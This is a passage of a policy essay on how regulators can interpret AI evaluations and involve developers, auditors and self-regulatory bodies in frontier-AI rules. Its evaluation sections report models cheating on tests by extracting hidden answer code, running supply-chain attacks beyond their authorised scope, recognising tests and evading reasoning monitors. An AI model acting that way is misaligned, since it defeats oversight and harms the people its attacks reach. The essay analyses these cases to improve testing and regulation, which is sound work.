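Officials need some statistics to interpret test results. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. An official who sees ten failures in a row can rule out a success rate near 100%, but not one of 20%, which is high enough for a criminal who can try as often as he likes.

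### Tests that become too easy

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form, the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person t hours is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h well, testers need plenty of tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) uses take a person eight hours or longer. Suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours and b were 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 21 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 25. The second model can handle work twice as long, but it would complete only about four more tasks, and a few lucky runs could hide that difference. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

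The human times are uncertain too. A METR (2026) note on its modelling assumptions estimates that correcting for errors in these times could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% cut. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. A January note from METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A legislature that wrote a 20-hour horizon into a statute would therefore be setting a threshold that METR cannot yet measure reliably.

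New tests can challenge models again, though perhaps not for long. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the cybersecurity test Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.4 times in the five months specialists spend building a test like this, so the specialists have to design it for models that don't exist yet.

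A test that the best models always pass shows only their minimum ability. It can still separate them from weaker models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. Testers can also make tests difficult by using real-world systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a private security company's tests on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the earlier model on most of these tests, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier.

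### When cheating changes the score

METR could not get a trustworthy time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
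| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the model can do the work as set. If the test is meant to measure hacking ability, it may understate the danger, because breaking into the scoring system takes some of the same skills. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable.

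METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may be right, but an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own numbers when its main measurement failed. UK AISI ran into the same problem and reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

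A regulator can reduce disputes by deciding how to count cheating before it sees the results, and by publishing them under each counting method. It also needs people to read the records of the runs. METR uses software to flag possible cheating, but several human reviewers check the flagged runs before METR finalizes the score.

### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It determines which tools the model has and how much it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with a standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its private reasoning and summarised long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

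The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and 35.2% without them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard harness is better for comparing companies and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's features. Journalists still compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this mistake too.

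OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had a reason to find out why the score was low, because it made its product look bad. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, a low score makes the product look safe, so a developer has less reason to report that the settings are wrong. A law could therefore require developers to give testers the settings they use in their own products, and to run the same tests themselves with those settings. A large gap between the testers' score and the developer's would be a sign to officials that something was wrong.

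### Mistakes in the test itself

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

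Faulty tests lower scores by marking good answers wrong, while memorized answers make a model look more capable than it is. No fixed adjustment to the total can correct for both, so someone has to check the problems one by one. A regulator that uses a public test to save money should therefore budget for specialists to audit it, and keep some problems secret.

Zero Energy also had an error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes UK AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can break in. UK AISI disclosed the error with its results and plans to test both levels of access in the next version.

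### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with no errors may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. It does little to weaken evidence that a model has a skill, since a model that breaks into a simulated network can do so whether or not it knew the network was fake. A failure is less informative, because the model might have held back. Awareness most undermines tests of whether a model will misbehave when it can, because a model that behaves well while observed may not continue to do so afterwards.

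Developers and testers have both seen signs of this. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models reasoning about how they will be graded. In September, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable. Testers can look for such reasoning if the developer lets them read it. But OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that told them to do so.

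Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model can recognise tests. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is bad, meaning that it breaks its instructions in 30% of real tasks. Ten test runs find no violations. If the model cannot recognise tests, a bad model would pass all ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, and the official's estimate that the model is bad should fall from 50% to about 3%. If a bad model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, it breaks its instructions in only 3% of runs. It would then pass all ten with probability 0.97^10, or about 74%, and the official's estimate should fall only to 42%. More runs would help a little in that case, but they would not help if a bad model recognised every test and behaved well in all of them.

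METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or only avoiding detection, and a test shortly before release does not give them that access.

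### Results that officials have been able to use

Public testers have still given officials some definite findings. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May, a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

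The rise from three to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally capable. The later version was also the first model to solve a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The April finding that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself was more useful to officials. UK AISI noted that its range had no active defenders, so it could not say how Mythos would do against a well-protected target.

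In September the institute published findings on how GPT-6 Astra behaves when nobody has asked it to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figures were 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the exercise, and Astra still occasionally attacked them after UK AISI clarified the limits in the instructions.

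OpenAI's own test ranked the models the other way round. When given difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be correct, because the situations differed. OpenAI had based its test on the Hugging Face incident, so an official should ask whether Astra's training had included anything similar. UK AISI says the main limitation of its own figure is that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

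Together, the two percentages give an official good reason not to rely on instructions alone to keep a model within its limits, though neither is a forecast of how often Astra will attack real software. In UK AISI's records, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A company can fix this problem before anyone settles how well Astra recognises simulations.

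The Zero Energy result led to advice within a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* adds that the NCSC considered risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Little of this advice depends on the exact success rate, so it applies even if the simulation was easier than a real network.

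The AI Security Institute points out that defenders can also use tests to estimate how long they have to prepare before the newest abilities reach open-weight models. It found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open-weight models with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, but hospitals and other defenders can use it to plan.

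### What to do when a test is inconclusive

Officials often cannot tell from a test whether a model has crossed a legal line. In that case, they can treat the model as if it has, ask the developer for a reasoned argument that it is safe, or allow the release and monitor what happens.

| Response | Main cost | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as over the line | Safeguards, delays and blocked harmless requests, borne by the developer and its users | Little to apply the rule, but testing experts to lift it |
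| Ask for a safety case | Staff time for the developer to write it and for officials to examine it | Interactional, with specialists in testing and in the risk |
| Monitor use after release | Continuing computing and staff costs, and less privacy for users | Engineers to run the monitoring, and inspectors who can question them |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR's usual method would put GPT-5.6 Sol below that threshold, and the other two methods would put it above. A precautionary rule would impose the safeguards, even though METR doubted that the model was far ahead of its rivals. This could waste money, but it would give the developer a reason to help produce a clearer test. If doubt always favoured release, the developer would benefit from inconclusive tests.

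Companies already attach safeguards to classifications of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. A regulator that used the same approach would need to review each classification by a set date. Otherwise, almost every new model could end up above the threshold, and the regulator would no longer know which ones needed its attention.

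A *safety case* is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. If a model might help with cyberattacks, the developer could argue that the model can't provide that help, or that its safeguards would stop people from getting it. To support the first argument, the developer would have to show that its tests covered the hard parts of an attack, that the testers used suitable settings, and that the model performed as well as it could. If a test is inconclusive, an official can then see which part of the argument it weakens and ask for better evidence there.

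But the developer writes the case and knows what the official wants to read. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests the official would judge better after hearing an opposing side, so a regulator should pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release. That roughly doubles the expert work, so it makes sense only for the few models whose risks could be catastrophic.

Monitoring records what a model does, so it doesn't depend on predicting how the model will behave. OpenAI monitors sessions in which Astra uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Monitoring can work well for frequent, moderate harms, where the developer can spot a pattern and correct it. It works poorly for biological weapons, because the first failure could be a disaster, and for open-weight models, because the developer cannot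 see how people use their copies. In those cases officials have to decide before release, even if the evidence is still weak.

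## Deciding what part developers should have in writing the rules

Officials who must decide on weak evidence need to hear what developers know. Developers also want a say in the rules, and the facts they supply are easy to confuse with their arguments for particular wording because the same staff often provide both. A government can involve developers in at least six ways, which the table orders roughly by how much of the wording developers control.

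| Developer's role | What the state learns | What control it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Giving evidence | Facts about models, tests and incidents | None over the wording, though the company chooses what to stress |
| Commenting on drafts | Which duties are unclear or unworkable | Little, if others can comment too |
| Co-writing a code | How experienced staff do the work | Some of the detail, and often the pace |
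| Having its own safety framework made the legal standard | How each company manages risk in practice | The choice of safeguards, and later changes to them |
| Drafting the statute | What a company would accept, in words ready for a vote | The starting point for negotiation |
| Running a self-regulatory body | How industry staff test models and respond to new problems | Daily rule-writing and enforcement, unless a public agency can overrule the body |

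The order is rough. Congress can rewrite or ignore a company's bill, but a company whose own framework is the legal standard can change that standard by itself.

The government gets most of its facts through evidence and comments. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, gives the best reason to involve developers further, which is that insiders hold some of the relevant information as *tacit knowledge*. A law can make a company hand over its documents, but staff know things from experience that they never wrote down. For example, a draft rule might require developers to record every action their AI agents take. An engineer might point out that one agent can start hundreds of others, and that the record is useless unless it shows which agent started which. Few officials would think of this, but once they hear it they can write the rule themselves.

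### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act left much of the detail of its duties for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write it, and Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, civil-society groups, copyright holders and researchers, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its target date.

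Developers did not write the code, but they had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected that this gave large companies privileged access. Separate meetings can be useful because a company will say more about its security when its rivals are not listening. But critics cannot answer arguments they have not heard, so the chairs of a process like this should at least publish a summary of what each company asked for.

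In the third draft, the chairs stopped requiring every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess large-scale illegal discrimination and moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final code names four risks that these providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The shorter list suited developers, who had less to test. It also fits the view that the strictest duties should focus on dangers that come from the most capable models. The drafts alone don't show which reason persuaded the chairs.

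By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The Commission also had to approve the code before companies could rely on it, so a public body made the final decision. The companies' influence came mainly from their freedom not to sign. A voluntary code fails if nobody signs it, so its drafters have a reason to drop whatever the largest developers will not accept.

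### California's "trust but verify"

California gives developers more control over the content. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the principle of "trust but verify", and SB 53 turned it into law a few months later. Each frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Because the state does not prescribe one method for all of them, it can compare how several companies manage the same risk.

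In exchange, the state lets each company choose its own safeguards. If one company promises to delay any model that fails a certain test, another promises only to "consider" a delay, and both release models that fail, only the first has broken the law. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. They can also weaken a framework later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state could limit both problems by requiring more detail. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law, treats the level of detail as one of California's important early choices.

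The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that California had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's plan to oversee private verifiers should answer part of this objection. From January 2027, the state must also publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports. These will show legislators which problems are common, but the state will remove identifying details, so the public will not learn which companies had them.

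*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. This could mean that developers can in effect veto a bill, or that legislators preferred to start with duties they knew companies could meet. The Carnegie study supports California's law but treats it as a first step. It will be easier to tell the two explanations apart when the state tries to go beyond what companies already do.

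### Anthropic's draft bill

Most legislators lack the technical staff to write an AI statute, so a company that drafts one gives them a text they can vote on. Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflected a framework the company had released in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covered developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

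Most of the criticism concerned how the government could stop a dangerous model. The process would have four steps:

1. A developer hires and pays an outside evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department. The payment cannot depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, by the same thresholds of deaths and damage as in California, it tells the department within 72 hours.
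3. The department prepares its own detailed case and asks a federal court in Washington to halt the model. No other federal body may suspend it.
4. The judge decides every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that, under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would not have to consider the harm that could follow from leaving a model in use (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If the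 draft's standards turned out to be too weak, only Congress could raise them, and it has yet to pass a federal AI safety law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published with his own replies. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also pointed out that federal law overrides state law in other safety fields, such as nuclear power, and that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation.

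Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse of government power after the government shut down its models in June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit that power if they did not trust the president to use it responsibly. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

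The draft also draws on useful knowledge. It would let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally, and it would require a report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside systems. Bullock considers its rules on auditors' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act's. A company that has dealt with evaluators and escaped models is well placed to write such clauses, but less well placed to decide what a judge should weigh, because a mistaken halt would harm the company, while much of the harm from a late one would fall on the public. Legislators could keep the court's role and add one sentence requiring the judge to consider both risks.

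With this draft, Anthropic may also have asked for less in private than in public. In June the company said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal (Quartz, 2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued in one of the reactions Mowshowitz collected that the draft was weaker than the June framework and, in places, than existing state laws. He concluded that, by Anthropic's own test, it should not override any of those laws. Cimino says the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants, which is normal in a negotiation. But a company that opens with a compromise may end up with something even weaker.

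*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the bill's wording on state law "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. The revision shows that criticism can improve a company's draft once outsiders can read it.

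### A self-regulatory body for AI

Some developers would go further and have the industry help run its own regulator. In July 2026, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

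In his plan, industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose the tests that define a frontier model and update them perhaps every three months. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. The body would develop its first tests with the developers' help and later build its own secret tests.

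*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon backed the plan and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Bengio wanted a clear route from voluntary to mandatory rules. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a self-regulatory body. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets agencies pay. At that price, the regular budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre would cover ten engineers. A private body could pay more and would not have to follow all the procedures that slow down agency rules. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom, but it has never done so. It has, however, set up self-regulatory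 bodies for finance, electricity and horse racing.

Thomas also proposes strong limits on the industry. Independent members would hold a majority of the board, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule. The supervisor could order the body to propose a rule by a certain date, and write its own if the proposal was inadequate.

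He would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that the body would not depend on a few AI developers. The charge would only partly achieve this, because some of the largest sellers of computing power, such as Google and Amazon, also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do.

Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of federal securities law and on the SEC's supervision. No equivalent federal law covers frontier AI. If a broker cheats a client, FINRA can apply rules that Congress and the SEC have approved. An AI body that found a model somewhat useful to hackers would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a decision for elected officials. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers well even under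 SEC supervision.

FINRA's record somewhat supports the worry about leniency. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but did not use it on any firm in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. However, SLCG is not a neutral judge because it advises on securities lawsuits, and one year is a short period to judge by.

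Capture would probably be easier in AI because the industry has so few members. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. A single broker has little influence over FINRA, but one of five AI developers could threaten to withdraw its staff, money or models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes that industry pay for shared testing equipment, but that only neutral sources pay for defining "safe". It would also make companies commit money and model access together for several years, so that no company could quietly withdraw either.

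The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that close supervision would remove much of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934, but by 1975 it had found enough gaps to expand the SEC's control over their rules and decisions. The Constitution also limits how far Congress can hand coercive powers to private bodies. Cato therefore proposes that competing private bodies develop tests and audit companies, while federal agencies keep the power to compel disclosure, impose penalties and suspend models. This division suits the work, since building tests takes contributory expertise and imposing penalties mainly takes legal authority. Cato also wants a common federal minimum, because competing bodies could attract business by being lenient.

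The White House accord of September 2026 contains no such division of powers, because it relies on the six companies to keep their promises. The government got an agreement without waiting for Congress, which is an advantage when models change quickly. But what the government learns depends on what the companies and their auditors choose to share. If a company breaks its promises while publicly claiming to keep them, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat this as deception, but a company that openly abandons the accord would be harder to punish.

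### What would count as capture

People can easily accuse a company of capturing its regulator, but the accusation is hard to prove. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition. He found, for example, that in the 1930s American states tended to set tighter weight limits on trucks where trucks competed more directly with railways.

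Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused this shift. They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm. Companies can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules, the reverse of what Stigler described.

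| Form of capture | How it works | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that keep rivals out | Large companies support costly duties that newcomers cannot afford | The duties reduce little risk, and large companies asked for them |
| Rules that companies weaken | Companies persuade officials to remove or soften duties | Drafts become weaker after private meetings, without a good public reason |
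| Shared outlook | Officials come to think like the people they meet and may later work with | Officials side with industry even without pressure, while outsiders with the same facts disagree |
| Dependence on industry information | Officials know only what companies tell them | Officials often change their minds when independent evidence arrives |

Anthropic's bill doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The company clearly tried to influence the law, but Congress has not adopted the draft, and people disagree about whether it would serve the public. The change to the EU's list of risks is a better candidate, because it appeared in the code and reduced developers' work. A researcher would still need to compare what developers asked for with what changed, and find that the chairs had no good independent reason for the change.

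Developers who support a FINRA-like body could be trying to keep rivals out. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below the frontier, which counts against that explanation. The explanation would become more plausible if the large developers later lowered the threshold to include smaller competitors without evidence that those competitors were dangerous.

Lobbying money shows how hard a company tries to influence politics, but not whether it succeeds. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterm elections and then took $25 million back. Spending on that scale is a reason to look closely at which laws changed, but it doesn't measure capture, partly because companies may spend on opposite sides.

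Career moves alone are also weak evidence. Three people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports under the law. The study discloses all three moves and that each man had finished his work on it before changing jobs. Two others on the writing team now work for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker.

These moves show how small the pool of specialists is, but not that anyone softened a recommendation in the hope of a job. Stronger evidence would be a draft that became more favourable to a company while one of its writers was discussing a job there. A researcher could also study many such experts to see whether those who later joined developers had given more lenient advice than colleagues who didn't. A state can reduce the risk by asking advisers to disclose job talks and to stop advising until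 the talks end.

### What happened at Boeing

Aviation offers a precedent for letting companies check their own products on the state's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check whether designs meet its standards. This lets the agency use many more engineers than it could employ, and commercial flying became very safe under such arrangements.

The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the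 FAA group responsible for pilot training.

Pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA also mattered. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. A specialist with all the skill the state needs may still hesitate to delay an employer's product. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and limiting what it could delegate.

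AI developers face some of the same conditions. Their staff know a model better than any official does, the model can change after an early assessment, and a bad result can delay a valuable launch. Developers should therefore have to report important changes made after testing, and their safety staff should be able to contact the regulator without going through their managers.

But aviation had advantages that AI lacks. Boeing's employees applied the FAA's standards, whereas a developer in California writes much of its own standard. Investigators could recover flight data from the wreckage and trace the fault, and authorities around the world could ground every 737 MAX. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Delegation failed in aviation despite these advantages, so it will probably need tighter limits in AI.

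### When banks measured their own risk

Banking shows what can happen when a company's own measurements determine how strictly it is regulated. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, let large banks use their own models to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Regulators supplied a formula that turned this estimate into a requirement for *capital*, the funding a bank must have to absorb losses.

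Under the standard formula for company loans, a bank that estimated a 1% yearly chance of default on a €100 million loan needed about €7.4 million in capital. If its model produced an estimate of 0.5%, the bank needed only about €5.6 million. It could use the difference to support more lending, so it gained from a low estimate even if the estimate was wrong.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later studied this incentive in Germany, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks' own models rated loans as less risky than the older, simpler method did, but the loans under those models defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that bank staff knew about the extra risk. Basel II took effect too late to explain most of the lending behind the 2008 financial crisis, but the study is good evidence that letting companies measure their own risk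 can mislead a regulator.

A developer that tests its own models has a similar incentive, because a low score on a dangerous ability can mean fewer safeguards. But an AI regulator is in a weaker position than a bank regulator, who can compare predicted defaults with real ones across thousands of loans. Officials cannot check a forecast about pandemics this way, and they should not wait for the data to do so.

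One method from banking could still help. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a study in which many banks had rated the same borrowers. Their ratings differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%. An AI regulator could likewise ask several developers to test the same model and see whose methods gave unusually low scores.

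Bank regulators also agreed in 2017 that a bank could not use its own models to reduce its capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The equivalent in AI would be a minimum set of safeguards that every frontier developer must have, whatever its own tests show. Developers could still use their expertise to go beyond the minimum.

### Safeguards for working with developers

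Publishing drafts is the easiest safeguard. Within days of the leak, outsiders noticed that Anthropic's bill did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving a model in use. Congress could require its members to publish any bill text a company gives them and to name the company. Companies might then give more of their advice in conversation, so members should also record meetings at which companies propose wording.

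When developers help write a code, someone without a stake in the result should decide what goes into it. The EU's independent chairs are a good model. A government could also ask chairs to have no financial ties to developers and to wait a year after serving before working for one. Some good candidates would refuse, because the people who understand frontier models are often the ones developers want to hire. A shorter wait, with pay, might be a reasonable compromise.

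Independent chairs also need to hear from people other than developers. A large company can assign several lawyers and engineers to each draft, while a small charity may have one person who reads it in the evening. Paying ten public-interest experts $200,000 a year each for a ten-month process would cost a government about $1.7 million. Some of these experts should have experience testing models, since a group that can only object in general terms will lose arguments about detail.

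The people who write a rule should also have to explain important changes. They could publish who asked for each change, what evidence they gave and why the drafters agreed. This would have made it much easier to judge why the EU's list of risks became shorter. Thomas wants similar duties for the government agency that would supervise the self-regulatory body he proposes, along with public comment and court review, because officials can abuse their influence too.

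Finally, the state should decide whether a rule takes effect, and it must be able to refuse the industry's proposal. An agency that could not write an alternative would have little choice but to accept the companies' text. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor writes the rule itself if the industry's proposal is inadequate, so the plan depends on companies believing that the supervisor can. The supervisor therefore needs at least a small team that can draft and test a technical rule, even if it rarely has to.

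## Using outside auditors and evaluators inside companies

A government can also get technical expertise from private organisations that it licenses to check developers' safety work. Officials would then judge a few auditors instead of every model, which may take fewer experts.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, who also proposed the register of frontier models, set out a plan for *regulatory markets* in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each car company must hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators compete on price and method, and a regulator loses its licence if its clients' cars crash too often. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that a scientific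 panel set up by the UN has since listed regulatory markets among its options for AI.

Regulatory markets share the advantages in pay and speed that Thomas claims for a self-regulatory body, but a company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. In car safety, the government can detect leniency by counting crashes. It has no similar count for catastrophic AI risks, so it needs experts to judge the regulator's work.

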